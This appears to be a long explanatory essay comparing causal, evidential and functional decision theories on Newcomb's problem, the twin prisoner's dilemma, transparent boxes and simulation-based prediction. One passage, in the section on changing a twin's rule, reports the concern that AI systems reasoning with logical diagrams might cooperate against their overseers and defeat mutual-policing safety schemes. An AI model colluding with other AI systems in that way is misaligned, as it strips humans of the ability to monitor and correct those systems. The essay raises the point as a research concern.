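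Longer records reduce the uncertainty. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Seeing every flip in one batch leaves, on average, only about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side was more common in the other. Repetition would also help with the two noisy copies, if somebody could reset each of them and ask it eleven times. Even with an error rate of 10%, the majority of a copy's eleven answers would be wrong only about 0.03% of the time, and the uncertainty about the output would fall below 0.004 bits.

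This answers part of MacAskill's objection. If the agent expects two processes to match closely, they share a variable that does not depend on how anyone reads their symbols. They share none if she expects no correlation, as with the economy. She still has to decide which observable parts to compare, and Wentworth and Lorell assume that people can agree on this. In Newcomb's problem the payoffs help her decide, because they depend only on the number of boxes taken and whether the opaque one is full.

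A variable can meet the conditions without being a computation. Suppose a gene always settles both the agent's act and the prediction. Her version of the gene then screens off the act from the prediction, and an observer can recover that version from either one, so it is a natural latent for the same reason that Andy's output is. The coarse choice and the later count of boxes are also both natural latents for Andy and his copy, so the conditions do not determine which of them belongs before the filling of the box.

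An agent who follows FDT needs to draw both distinctions. She can do this only if she knows how the predictor works, as in the case of the two predictors with identical records.

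## Which node the agent should treat as its choice

Suppose the agent knows how the predictor works and has drawn the correct diagram. She still has to turn the question "What if I took one box?" into an intervention on some node. She can use Pearl's method to work out what follows from setting a variable, but the method doesn't determine which variable her question is about.

Salamon's essay *Decision theory* illustrates the gap with the example of a beach. The season affects whether it is sunny, and the sunshine and the day of the week affect how many people come. To work out whether more people would have come last Wednesday if it had been sunny, we set the weather to "sunny", keep the day as Wednesday and ignore the season. Salamon admits that this skips the step of translating an English "if" into a list of variables to change. The answer to Newcomb's problem depends on that translation,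 which is uncontroversial in the beach example.

### Three nodes she could set

Salamon considers three candidates: the agent's act, her "innards" and the output of her algorithm. The innards are the physical circuitry between what she senses and what she does. Salamon draws a separate diagram for each candidate, but as readers of the essay worked out in the comments, a single chain can hold all three. For a predictor who scans brains, the diagram is then:

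- output of the algorithm → inner workings → act → payoff
- inner workings → prediction → contents of the box → payoff

Let the predictor be right 99% of the time, and let p be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full before she considers either act. The expected values depend on the node she sets:

| Node she sets | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Act | $1,000,000p | $1,000,000p + $1,000 |
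| Inner workings | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Output of the algorithm | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Setting the act deletes the arrow that connects it to her inner workings, so the prediction doesn't change and taking both boxes is better by $1,000. Setting either of the other nodes keeps that arrow, so the act and the prediction change together and taking one box is better by $979,000.

An agent sets her inner workings by asking which workings would have the best results and then doing what someone with those workings would do, not by rewiring her brain. This favours taking one box only if the node covers her workings at the time of the scan as well as at the time of the choice. If the node covered only the present state of her brain, setting it would not change the prediction, just as setting her act would not.

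The second and third options lead to different choices when nobody has been scanned. Suppose the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent who has never examined her but may be running the same algorithm. If she treats her inner workings as her choice, she cooperates only if having cooperative workings would physically cause the opponent to cooperate, which it would not here. If she treats the algorithm's output as her choice, she cooperates as long as she thinks it likely enough that the opponent's act also comes from that output.

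The agent has to treat whichever node she sets as independent of everything that node does not influence. If she sets her act, she ignores its correlation with the prediction. If she sets her inner workings, she ignores their resemblance to the opponent's, however close. Even if she sets her algorithm's output, she ignores its correlation with the outputs of similar algorithms, unless the diagram has arrows from her algorithm's output to theirs.

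### FDT's formula

Yudkowsky and Soares choose the output. Let P be the agent's probabilities, G her diagram and x what she has observed. CDT and FDT then differ as follows:

CDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximises E[U | do(A = a), x]

FDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximises E[U | do("FDT(P, G, x)" = a)]

The quotation marks show that the expression inside "do" is the name of a node, not its value. Under FDT, the observation x is part of that name, whereas under CDT the agent conditions on x. This difference doesn't matter in the usual problem, where the agent sees nothing relevant to the prediction before she chooses.

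With the second formula, the agent's model contains a node for the result of the calculation she is using the model to perform. This isn't circular, because she needs only a name for that result, not its value. A theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938 shows how to build a program that contains an accurate description of itself and can use that description.

FDT takes the diagram G as given because Yudkowsky and Soares found no way to do without it. They consider an operator that would compute, for any logical claim, what else would be true if that claim were true, but they do not know how to define one.

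They also consider whether the agent could avoid impossible suppositions by asking "What if I used a different function?" instead of "What if my decision function had a different output?" The new question describes something possible, since a programmer could install another function. But the predictor modelled the function the agent actually has. To make the prediction match her choice, she would have to imagine that everyone who predicts her real function treats it as if it behaved like the new one, which is the same impossible supposition as before.

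A common objection to FDT is that an agent who foresees that she will almost certainly take one box is also about 99% certain that the box is full, so she might as well take both. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that under their formula, considering two boxes means supposing that FDT has a different output. Her confidence that the box is full depended on the original output, so under this supposition the box has only a 1% chance of being full, and taking both has an expected value of $11,000.

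### A node for every rule

FDT's formula changes two things at once. The agent stops setting her act, and she adopts a diagram in which an abstract output influences physical events. MacDermott and colleagues separate the two changes with their mechanised graphs, in which a second node for each ordinary variable sets its probabilities given its ordinary causes. For the act, that node is the agent's decision rule. Leaving out the mechanism of the payoff, Newcomb's problem looks like this:

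- decision rule → act → payoff
- decision rule → mechanism of the prediction → prediction → payoff

For example, the decision rule "take one box" gives one-boxing a probability of 1 and leads the predictor to adopt a mechanism that forecasts one-boxing with a probability of 0.99.

Writing R for the decision rule, the agent now has three quantities to choose from:

- EDT: E[U | A = a]
- CDT: E[U | do(A = a)]
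- setting the rule: E[U | do(R = r)]

The third gives $990,000 for the rule "take one box" and $11,000 for "take both". This calculation requires no abstract computations, because the predictor studied the agent, including her rule, and an ordinary chain of causes leads from the rule to the money. A follower of CDT could accept the whole graph and object only to the choice of node.

The objection would have some force, because an agent who adopts the rule "take one box" only after the predictor has examined her can influence only her act, as with Spohn's decisions.

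### Two ways to change a twin's rule

It matters in the twin prisoner's dilemma, but not in Newcomb's problem, whether the agent thinks of her rule as a physical fact about her or as a logical fact about her code. Yudkowsky and Soares give the dilemma the same payoffs as Newcomb's problem. If both players cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

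In MacDermott and colleagues' version, the agent can see that her opponent has the same source code as she does. She knows the code will compile into the same policy for both of them, but she can find out what the policy does only by deciding.

According to MacDermott and colleagues, anyone who draws a causal model must specify how to measure each variable and how to intervene on it. People usually leave this unsaid because it is obvious. Here an intervention on the agent's rule could be physical or logical. A physical one changes the rule in her case alone:

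- source code → agent's rule → agent's act → payoff
- source code → twin's rule → twin's act → payoff

A logical one changes the rule wherever the code compiles:

- agent's rule → agent's act → payoff
- agent's rule → twin's rule → twin's act → payoff

In the physical diagram, setting the agent's rule deletes the arrow from the source code to that rule, and the twin still cooperates with probability q. Cooperating is worth $1,000,000q and defecting $1,000,000q + $1,000, so she defects. In the logical diagram, the twin's rule changes with hers. Cooperating is worth $1,000,000 and defecting $1,000, so she cooperates.

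| Method | Newcomb's problem | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| EDT: condition on the act | one box | cooperate |
| CDT: set the act | two boxes | defect |
| Set the rule, physical diagram | one box | defect |
| Set the rule, logical diagram (FDT) | one box | cooperate |

In the third row, the agent chooses a rule instead of an act. This is enough for one-boxing, because the predictor examined the rule and the prediction is therefore downstream of it, but it is not enough for cooperation, because the twin did not examine the agent's rule. The two players' rules are alike only because they come from the same code, and intervening on one of them removes that link. EDT gives the same advice in both diagrams because conditioning, unlike intervening, lets the agent reason backward along an arrow.

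The physical diagram would also yield cooperation if the agent treated a node further up, the source code, as its choice. Setting the source code would change both twins' rules, and every arrow involved would be an ordinary physical cause. But this works only for twins with a shared origin. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine finding two calculators on different sides of the universe, one built by humans and the other by aliens who discovered arithmetic independently. They also imagine two species that independently arrive at the same decision theory. Such agents have no common source code to set, so the diagram needs a logical arrow if one is to cooperate because the other will do the same.

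The graphs also let an agent treat her act as her choice in a logical diagram. MacDermott and colleagues would reverse the arrow between rule and act, so that choosing an act changes the rule and, through it, the prediction or the twin's act. The agent then takes one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperates with her twin. The reversed arrow resembles Spohn's backward arrow.

MacDermott and colleagues are interested in these cases because people can copy or inspect an AI system's code, which they can rarely do with a human mind. Some AI safety proposals would have several systems police one another, in the hope that they won't cooperate. But systems that reason as in the last row of the table might cooperate against their overseers.

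### Imagining a world that cannot exist

A follower of CDT will object that an agent should not use the logical diagram to decide, because she can bring about only what her act physically causes. Yudkowsky gives two arguments against this objection, one about the diagram and one about the world the agent imagines when she uses it.

Yudkowsky describes Bob, a follower of CDT who has watched the predictor play a thousand games without a mistake. In Bob's diagram for the other players, the choice and the prediction have a common cause. When his own turn comes, Bob deletes the causes of his choice, so his diagram of himself differs from the one that worked a thousand times. Yudkowsky asks, "Why does Bob think he is a special case?"

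This can cost Bob money. Suppose the opaque box was full in 63 of the last 100 games. Bob has not yet worked out what he will do, so he gives it a 63% chance of being full now. He can press a third button that takes both boxes and also stakes $100 on a bet that pays $500 if the opaque box is full. He values the bet at 0.63 × $500 − $100 = $215, so he presses the button. The predictor foresaw that he would take both boxes, so the opaque box is empty and he loses his $100.

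Bob could have avoided this by working out that he would take both boxes and lowering his probability before he chose. CDT allows him to do that. So the bet shows that a follower of CDT has to predict himself to choose well, but not that he should take one box.

Yudkowsky's other argument develops his complaint that a follower of CDT imagines Andy taking one box after his simulation took two, as if the same multiplication could have two answers. It can be sensible to reason about something that may turn out to be impossible, as mathematicians did before Fermat's last theorem was proved, when they asked what would follow if it were false. But in Andy's case, the contradiction is visible while he is imagining it.

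Yudkowsky concedes that followers of TDT also imagine impossible worlds. A fixed computation has one output, so every option except the one an agent takes was impossible from the start. The difference, he says, is that a follower of TDT does not yet know which of the worlds she imagines are impossible. This difference is smaller than it first seems, because someone who has read about TDT knows that it recommends taking one box and still has to consider taking two. Yudkowsky replies that she does not know her decision as a logical fact while there is any chance that further thought will change it. His case against CDT therefore depends on how much that remaining doubt matters.

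Yudkowsky and Soares give a stronger example, in which CDT's supposition leads to a choice that looks bad regardless of one's view of Newcomb's problem. They adapt it from "Death in Damascus", a story Gibbard and Harper made popular. Death perfectly predicts where a man will be tomorrow and will wait for him there. The man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo at a cost of $1,000, and he values survival at $1,000,000.

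Under FDT, he supposes that Death's appointment changes with his decision. He will die in either city, so he stays and saves the $1,000. Under CDT, he holds Death's location fixed. If he expects to stay, Death is probably in Damascus and he should flee, but if he expects to flee, he should stay. Some followers of CDT say he should settle on the probabilities that make the two options equally good, which are 50.05% for Damascus and 49.95% for Aleppo. Each option then appears worth $499,500, although he knows he will die.

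Someone now offers him, for $1, a truly random coin that even Death cannot predict. If he uses the coin to choose the city, he has a 50% chance of survival, and his expected payoff is $499,500 before he pays the dollar. CDT already assigns that value to both staying and fleeing, so he turns the coin down. He gives up an even chance of living to save a dollar, because CDT calculates as if he already had that chance, although he does not believe he does. This example does not rely on the claim that one-boxers get rich, which two-boxers are used to dismissing.

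### What the causal theorist can say

Yudkowsky himself raises a reply that a follower of CDT might give. On this view, the proper way to test "What if I took one box?" is to have an outside force that the predictor did not foresee press the button. The contents of the box would stay the same, and whoever ended up with both boxes would have $1,000 more.

This reply also removes the contradiction. Andy's computation still outputs "two boxes", as it did in the simulation, and his act differs only because something else moved his hand. The imagined world is no more inconsistent than one in which somebody has taped a wrong number over a calculator's display. However, Andy is no longer imagining that he *decides* to take one box.

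The traditional defence of two-boxing is that the predictor rewards irrational people. One can invent a problem that rewards any bad rule, such as choosing whichever act comes first in the alphabet, but a predictor's payment would not persuade anyone to adopt that rule. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that Newcomb's predictor pays people for what they choose, however they arrive at the choice, so an agent only has to be predictably willing to take one box. This distinction is fair, but it will not persuade a follower of CDT, who thinks that by the time she chooses, it is too late to change the prediction.

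She may fall back on dominance and argue that two boxes pay more whatever is in the box. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that every method of imagining alternatives has its own version of dominance. Taking two boxes dominates if one holds the prediction fixed, but taking one box dominates if one holds fixed the *match* between prediction and choice. They compare holding the prediction fixed to imagining that a calculator working out 6288 + 1048 shows 3159 while the sum remains 7336. They are right that dominance cannot settle which node to set, because one must decide what to hold fixed before applying it. For the same reason, FDT's version of dominance is not an argument for FDT.

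### Are acts interventions?

Causal theorists evaluate an act by supposing that something outside the diagram sets it. Glymour and Meek traced much of the disagreement between EDT and CDT to the difference between acts and interventions, and they let an agent regard her own choice as an intervention. In their view, both camps can then use EDT's formula.

Stern, in *An Interventionist’s Guide to Exotic Choice*, sets out how this works. An intervention gets its own node, which has no causes in the diagram and fully determines the act. In Newcomb's problem the relevant path is:

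intervention → act ← predisposition → prediction

The act is a collider on this path. As long as the agent doesn't already know what she will do, her intervention is independent of the prediction, by the Markov condition. A full box is then equally probable whether she intervenes to take one box or to take both, so taking both has the higher expected value under EDT's formula. She gets CDT's answer by redescribing her options as interventions, without a special formula.

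Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, objects that such interventions may not exist. Suppose the agent's disposition completely determines her choice, and the predictor errs 1% of the time only because it detects her disposition imperfectly. Then no outside influence on her act can serve as the intervention. She still has a choice to make, as does a robot whose program determines everything it does, and a decision theory should be able to advise both.

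Suppose instead that an outside influence, such as random electromagnetic fluctuations in her muscles, occasionally makes her take the wrong number of boxes. These fluctuations fit the technical definition of an intervention, but she does not control them, and they do not respond to her beliefs or desires. If she judges one-boxing by what would be likely if a fluctuation caused it, she is evaluating a muscle spasm rather than a decision.

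Stern's account suggests a reply to both points. An interventionist can say that an agent must *represent* her choice as causally independent of the factors she is considering, even when it isn't. Standards of rational choice apply to genuine choices, and a choice is genuine only if those factors do not cause it. This would also explain why Bob treats himself as a special case, since he is deliberating about his own act but only predicting everyone else's.

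But in Newcomb's problem, the agent learns that this representation is false. She knows that the predictor has been right about people who deliberated exactly as she does and also thought their choices were independent. She may need to set that knowledge aside in order to deliberate at all, but it is not obvious that she should also set it aside when she calculates what she stands to win.

### Uncertain causes and a broken door

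Schwarz takes a third problem from a 2017 paper by Stern. If an agent is unsure of the causal facts, even her interventions can be evidence about things they do not influence. Suppose she gives equal credence to two hypotheses. Under the first, a certain intervention and a good outcome each have a 90% chance of occurring, independently of each other. Under the second, each has a 10% chance, again independently.

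She is certain that the intervention does not affect the outcome. But if she learns that she has intervened, the probability of the first hypothesis rises from 50% to 90%, and the probability of the good outcome rises from 50% to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. If she follows EDT's formula, she will intervene for the sake of the good news, which is what CDT was supposed to prevent.

Stern's remedy is to calculate the value of an act separately under each causal hypothesis K, and then average the results using the agent's present credence in each hypothesis:

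EU(a) = Σ_K Pr(K) · Σₓ Pr(x | do(A = a), K) · u(x)

The weights Pr(K) are the same for every act, so an act gains nothing by being evidence for a favourable hypothesis. Schwarz points out that once the formula has this form, the "do" is unnecessary. In Newcomb's problem, let one hypothesis be that the box is full and the other that it is empty. If the box is full with probability p, then ordinary conditioning within each hypothesis gives

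- one box: $1,000,000p
- both boxes: $1,001,000p + $1,000(1 − p) = $1,000,000p + $1,000

This gives CDT's usual margin of $1,000 without requiring the agent to pretend that anything intervenes on her. Schwarz notes that this approach is essentially the older version of CDT developed by Lewis and Skyrms.

Schwarz's version leaves the original question open, but the disagreement is now about which facts to hold fixed rather than which node to set. Taking two boxes wins because each hypothesis specifies what is in the box. If the hypotheses instead specified only the predictor's accuracy, conditioning on the act within each would favour taking one box. Schwarz defends specifying the contents on the ground that they are no longer a matter of chance when the agent decides. A defender of FDT would say that the contents still depend on the agent's output.

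FDT cannot drop "do" in the same way. A muscle spasm can change an act, but no event can change the output of a fixed computation, so an agent who follows FDT cannot interpret do(output = one box) as news that something has happened.

Stern himself keeps the interventions, but finds that they fail in another kind of case. He illustrates it with an example from Nevin Climenhaga. A burglar will pick one of the 1,000 houses in a neighbourhood at random and break down its door if necessary. A resident looks into an infallible crystal ball and sees that her front door will be down tomorrow morning. She must decide whether to kick it down herself, which would hurt her foot a little.

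If she leaves the door alone, the burglar has probably chosen her house. If she kicks it down, her kick explains the fallen door she saw, and the probability of a burglary falls to 1 in 1,000. This holds even if her kick is an intervention, because the fallen door is a common effect of the kick and the burglar, and she has already observed it. But her kick doesn't keep the burglar out, so by CDT's standards she should leave the door alone.

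Stern proposes that she should treat the fallen door, too, as the result of an intervention. This deletes the arrows into the door from the kick and the burglar, so the risk of a burglary is 1 in 1,000 whatever she does. To justify this, he requires a choice to be independent of its causes and also of anything the agent already has evidence about.

The remedy gives CDT's verdict but has a serious drawback, because the resident now deliberates as if she had seen something different from what the crystal ball showed her. Stern acknowledges that this could start an argument against CDT. If CDT's verdicts require people to stop updating on their evidence in the ordinary way, one may prefer to reject those verdicts.

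### How to find out what an intervention would do

An agent can apply any of these methods only if she can learn the probabilities it requires. MacDermott and colleagues describe how she might learn them. For EDT, she can watch people like herself face the same problem and record what they chose and what they won. For CDT, she needs something like a clinical trial, in which an experimenter assigns acts at random. The experimenter must work from outside the problem so that the predictor cannot foresee the assignments. To learn the physical effects of a rule, the experimenter assigns rules at random instead of acts.

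MacDermott and colleagues wrote in 2023 that people can often imagine how things would look under a logical intervention, such as making every instance of some code compile differently. But they said nobody could yet explain, even in principle, how to discover the effects of such interventions by observation and experiment. They thought this would take a formal theory of logical causality.

If an experimenter installs a new rule in one twin, the other behaves as before, as the physical diagram implies. To produce the effect in the logical diagram, the experimenter would have to install the new rule in both twins. But that assumes in advance which other agents' rules change with the first one's, and the experiment was meant to find that out.

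Yudkowsky argues that an agent cannot use experience to choose between EDT, CDT and TDT. An agent who foresees her own choice will predict its results correctly under all three, and the theories disagree only about acts she does not perform. He claims one advantage for TDT, which is that its followers also correctly predict what happens if they depart from their usual choice. If a follower of TDT takes both boxes once, out of curiosity, she will find the $1,000 she expected. A follower of CDT who knows that he normally takes both boxes expects to get nothing if he takes only one, but if he tries it, he will find a million dollars because the predictor will have foreseen the experiment.

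A follower of CDT can accept all of this. Yudkowsky has him answer that he would have to make a different prediction for that round. The experiment shows what happens to people whom the predictor expects to take one box, which nobody disputed, but it doesn't show what would have happened to a man facing an empty box if he had left the other one behind.

MacDermott and colleagues suggest a way round the missing procedure, which is to condition on the decision rule instead of setting it:

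E[U | R = r]

This requires only observations of people who follow various rules. It recommends one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperation with the twin, and MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. They say it seems to differ from FDT only in problems that philosophers regard as questionably defined, such as the smoking gene problem.

But some of those problems are the ones FDT's supporters use to distinguish it from EDT. In the earlier example, the predictor tests for a gene and is right 99% of the time. If the gene works by influencing which rule people follow, someone who conditions on the rule "take one box" becomes 99% confident that she has the one-box version. One-boxing is then worth $990,000 to her and two-boxing $11,000, the same as when the predictor models her reasoning. But FDT still recommends taking both boxes when the predictor uses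 the gene test. The substitute is easier to measure because it does not depend on why the rule and the prediction are correlated.

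## Visible predictions and agents who may be the simulation

A copy of an agent is sure to make the same choice only if it receives the same inputs, just as two calculators are sure to get the same answer only if they multiply the same numbers. David Lewis included this requirement in his method of prediction by simulation, which is to make a replica of the agent and "put my replica in a replica of my predicament". Neal points out that the predictor has to simulate the room as well as the person, because a choice might depend on whether the agent's pencil breaks during a calculation.

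In the usual problem the predictor can supply all these inputs in advance, because the agent sees only a closed box. If she can see inside it, the contents become one of her inputs. The predictor then needs to know the contents before it can run the copy, but the contents depend on what the copy chooses.

### Two transparent boxes

Suppose that both boxes are transparent, and that the predictor puts the million in the second box if and only if it forecasts that the agent will take that box alone. She looks at both boxes and then chooses. Her decision rule must now cover two cases, so there are four possible rules:

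| Decision rule | If the box is full | If the box is empty | Forecasts that would come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one | one box | one box | one box |
| Always both | both | both | both |
| Conform | one box | both | either |
| Defy | both | one box | neither |

A full box means that the predictor expected the agent to take one box. An agent who follows the last rule takes both boxes if she sees that the box is full, and one if it is empty. Neal notes that any prediction about her must be wrong, while an agent who conforms to the prediction always makes it correct.

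A student raised a similar case in *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, a transcript of computer scientist Scott Aaronson's class on free will. The student asked what would happen if the chooser could consult a perfect simulation of herself and then do the opposite. Aaronson answered that the predictor would fail, but that the chooser doesn't have a copy of the predictor's computer. With a transparent box she doesn't need one, because she can see the prediction.

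The diagram has a loop:

- prediction → contents of the box → act → prediction

The first two arrows are ordinary causes, since the predictor fills the box and the agent looks inside. The third represents the match between the prediction and the act. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the problem is not only causal. An agent who does the opposite of what was predicted also falsifies the purely statistical claim that the box is full in 99% of cases where the agent takes one box and empty in 99% of cases where she takes both.

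A prediction can be visible even when the box is closed. Neal discusses a story by Viger and colleagues in which an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. The contestant knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, so she can work out before she chooses that the opaque box is empty, just as if it were transparent.

### Predicting a response instead of an act

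One way to remove the loop is to forbid agents to follow rules that falsify the prediction. MacDermott and colleagues attribute this solution to Christopher Meacham. They prefer to change what the predictor forecasts, as Gary Drescher did in 2006. The predictor now fills the box if and only if it forecasts that the agent would take one box *on seeing it full*. It therefore knows what to show the copy, and the diagram becomes:

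- decision rule → prediction → contents of the box → act → payoff
- decision rule → act
- contents of the box → payoff

This has no loop, because a rule specifies what the agent would do in each case and does not depend on which case arises. MacDermott and colleagues make it a general principle that such problems should be stated so that an accurate prediction depends on the agent's decision rule, not on her act.

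The defiant agent no longer causes a contradiction. The predictor foresees that she would take both boxes if the second were full, so it leaves that box empty. She then takes only the empty box and gets nothing. The forecast was still correct, because it was about a full box that she never saw. (For the same reason, this predictor's record is harder to check. An empty box never tests the forecast, so an observer would have to show the agent a full one anyway.)

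Suppose the forecast is right 99% of the time. The four rules then have these expected winnings:

| Decision rule | If the forecast is right | If it is wrong | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always both | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |
| One if full, both if empty | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Always one | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| Both if full, one if empty | $0 | $1,001,000 | $10,010 |

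The expected payoff of the first rule is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. The expected payoff of the second is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. This is $10 more than the expected payoff of always taking one box, because the second rule takes the $1,000 when the other box is empty.

### Ignoring what one can see

An agent who follows CDT and sees the million takes both boxes, because $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. An agent who follows EDT does the same, because she already knows what the box contains, so her act is no longer evidence about it. Followers of either theory therefore nearly always find the box empty.

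Under FDT she takes one box, even though she can see the million. She sets the node "the output on seeing a full box" and does not condition on what she sees. If she supposes that this output is "take both boxes", the box has only a 1% chance of being full, although she is looking at a full one.

MacDermott and colleagues call this feature *updatelessness*. An updateless agent chooses the rule with the highest expected payoff according to the probabilities she had before she looked. They stress that she must choose a rule instead of an act and must also stop conditioning on what she sees. If she compared rules while taking the full box as given, "both if full" would be worth $1,001,000 and "one if full" $1,000,000, so she would take both boxes, even if she used a logical diagram. But an updateless version of CDT that uses only physical causes takes one box here, because the predictor examined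 her rule.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that most people think taking both boxes is rational here. They reply with a case from Derek Parfit. A driver finds a traveller dying in the desert and offers her a ride into the city if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the payment but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Once the traveller is safe, paying gains her nothing, so she would not pay if she followed CDT or EDT. If she can foresee this, she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves her behind. The ride corresponds to the full box, and paying corresponds to leaving the $1,000. Yet many people who would take both boxes think the traveller should pay. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the vivid image of money left on a table, or the moral overtones of the rescue, explains the difference.

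They also argue that an agent who follows EDT would pay for a blindfold. If the predictor foresees the blindfold and predicts the choice she will make while wearing it, she faces the ordinary problem, which is worth $990,000 to her instead of $11,000. She should therefore be willing to pay up to $979,000 to avoid seeing the contents, which is odd because the information is free.

These arguments show that it pays to be an agent who leaves the $1,000. Followers of CDT agree, and would commit in advance to leaving it, as in the ordinary problem. But some of them hold that an agent who made no such commitment should still take both boxes once she sees the million. The disagreement is over whether a rule worth adopting before she looked gives her a reason to follow it afterwards.

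### Two possible places in the diagram

CDT's argument for both boxes assumes the agent knows she is choosing after the predictor has filled the box. If the predictor ran a copy of her, the copy made the same assumption and was wrong.

Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, used this point to defend one-boxing on causal grounds. He had written about the idea twenty years earlier in a paper that the journal *Mind* rejected, and he credits Aaronson with finding it independently in 2005. Aaronson argues that a chooser could base her decision on anything, such as the number of letters in her first teacher's name. The predictor would therefore have to know everything about her, and its simulation would in effect create a copy of her. While she deliberates, she can't tell whether she is the original or the copy.

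The physical part of the diagram for Andy and his simulation already shows what follows:

- simulation's choice → contents of the box → payoff
- original's choice → payoff

The agent controls one of these two choices, but doesn't know which. Suppose she cares about the original's winnings and gives probability q to being the simulation:

| Who she is | Effect of taking one box instead of both | Change in the original's winnings |
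|---|---|---|
| The simulation | The predictor fills the opaque box | +$1,000,000 |
| The original | She leaves the other box behind | −$1,000 |

Under CDT, she takes one box if

$1,000,000 × q − $1,000 × (1 − q) > 0, or q > 1/1001

If she thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent, taking one box is worth $499,500 more in expectation than taking both. In its report of the physicist Patrick Hayden's account of the argument, FQxI's *Outside the Box* concludes that the agent should always assume that she is the simulation. But a probability of just over 0.1% is enough to favor taking one box.

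Taking both boxes no longer dominates, because it is better for the original but worse for the simulation, so a follower of CDT has to weigh the two. Neal finds that when the simulation is nearly perfect, EDT favours one box by about $999,000, twice as much as CDT does. Under CDT the agent counts only the effect of the choice she is making, whereas under EDT she also treats taking one box as evidence that the other choice is the same.

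*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) contrasts this argument with theories such as FDT. Under FDT, the agent's choice affects both the prediction and the act, whereas in this argument it affects one or the other, by ordinary causes that run forward in time. The argument therefore doesn't need an output node or the supposition that a fixed computation has a different result.

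### How likely she is to be the simulation

The value of q is less obvious when the predictor does not always simulate. Cooper and colleagues model a predictor that is right 75% of the time as one that first flips a coin. On heads it fills the box at random, and on tails it simulates the agent and follows the result, so there is one agent on heads and two on tails.

Philosophers disagree about such cases, the best known of which is the Sleeping Beauty problem. "Halfers" say that heads and tails remain equally likely, because the agent was going to face the boxes however the coin landed. On this view, she is the simulation with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. "Thirders" weight each possible position by the expected number of agents in it. This makes the three positions (the original after heads, the original after tails and the simulation after tails) equally likely, so she is the simulation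 with probability 1/3.

With these prizes, a follower of CDT takes one box on either view, but the two come apart for weak predictors. Let s be the probability that the predictor simulates her. For a thirder, q = s/(1 + s), and CDT's margin in favour of one box is

($1,000,000 × s − $1,000) / (1 + s)

The numerator equals her average gain from settling on one box before the game began. The margin is therefore positive when s is above 0.001, which means an accuracy above 50.05%, as under EDT. For a halfer, q = s/2, and s has to be about twice as large for the margin to be positive. If the predictor's accuracy is between 50.05% and about 50.1%, a halfer who follows CDT takes both boxes, although she would have done better on average by settling on one.

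Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved a general version of this result in 1997, for problems in which all the dependence comes from exact copies. If a policy has the highest expected payoff in advance, an agent who follows CDT and reasons as a thirder will never want to depart from it. This is because a small change in her policy matters at each position in proportion to how often she is there, and thirders use those proportions as probabilities. Jessica Taylor reached the same conclusion in 2016, showing that every optimal updateless policy is also acceptable under CDT with a thirder's beliefs.

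The converse is false, as an example from Neal can show. The predictor runs three simulations and follows the majority. If the agent takes one box with probability p each time, her choice as a simulation matters only when the other two disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). She is one of the simulations with probability 3/4, so CDT's margin in favour of one box is

3/4 × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − 1/4 × $1,000

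At p = 1 this margin is negative, because the other two simulations already guarantee the million. She then gains by occasionally taking both boxes, and the best policy is to take one box with probability about 0.99983, which earns eight cents more than always taking one box. But the margin is also negative at p = 0. An agent who expects every copy of herself to take both boxes can't change the majority by herself, so she has no reason to take one box, even though always taking both earns only $1,000. CDT with a thirder's beliefs therefore permits both this policy and the best one.

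### Seeing a million that may not exist

With transparent boxes, the simulated agent has to see the boxes' contents before it chooses. In the comments on Aaronson's *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18*, one reader asks what the simulated chooser finds when it opens the box, and another suggests that the predictor could end the simulation at that point. This would not work with transparent boxes, because to test the agent's response to a full box, the predictor must show the simulated agent a full box, whether or not it later fills the real one.

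An agent who sees the million therefore can't conclude that it exists. Suppose the predictor always runs one simulation, which always sees a full box, and a careless assistant reverses the result 1% of the time. If the agent's rule is to take both boxes when the second is full, the original sees a full box in only 1% of cases. A thirder who sees the million would then assign a probability of 1/1.01, or about 99%, to being the simulation. If the rule is to take only the second box, the original sees a full box in 99% of cases, and the probability is 1/1.99, or about 50%.

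Both figures are hundreds of times higher than she needs. Under CDT, as under FDT, she takes one box when she sees the million. But under CDT she doesn't have to ignore what she sees, because she conditions on it and is still unsure whether she is the simulation.

### Predictors that do not simulate

The argument fails if nothing in the prediction process could be the agent. One of Aaronson's students objected that a predictor could do well with limited data, and Aaronson agreed. He had once written a simple program that guessed which of two keys a person would press next, and it was right 70% to 80% of the time. That accuracy is far above the 50.05% at which EDT recommends taking one box, but the program did not contain a copy of the typist deliberating.

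Neal accepts this. He takes both boxes when the prediction comes from statistics and only one when it comes from a simulation of his thoughts, and he thinks CDT gives the right answer in both cases. He also thinks a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate people, so he concludes that CDT also recommends one-boxing in the case where people find it obvious.

A predictor that reaches the answer by a provably exact shortcut is a harder case. It may be perfectly accurate without ever reproducing the agent's experience of deliberating:

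| How the predictor works | CDT, if the agent may be a simulation | FDT |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a conscious copy of the agent | one box | one box |
| Proves what she will do by a shortcut | both boxes | one box |
| Tests for a gene | both boxes | both boxes |

The middle row assumes that she knows the predictor's method. If she is unsure whether it simulates her, and thinks that it ignores her reasoning if it doesn't, s becomes her probability that it simulates her. As a thirder, she then takes one box whenever s is above 0.1%.

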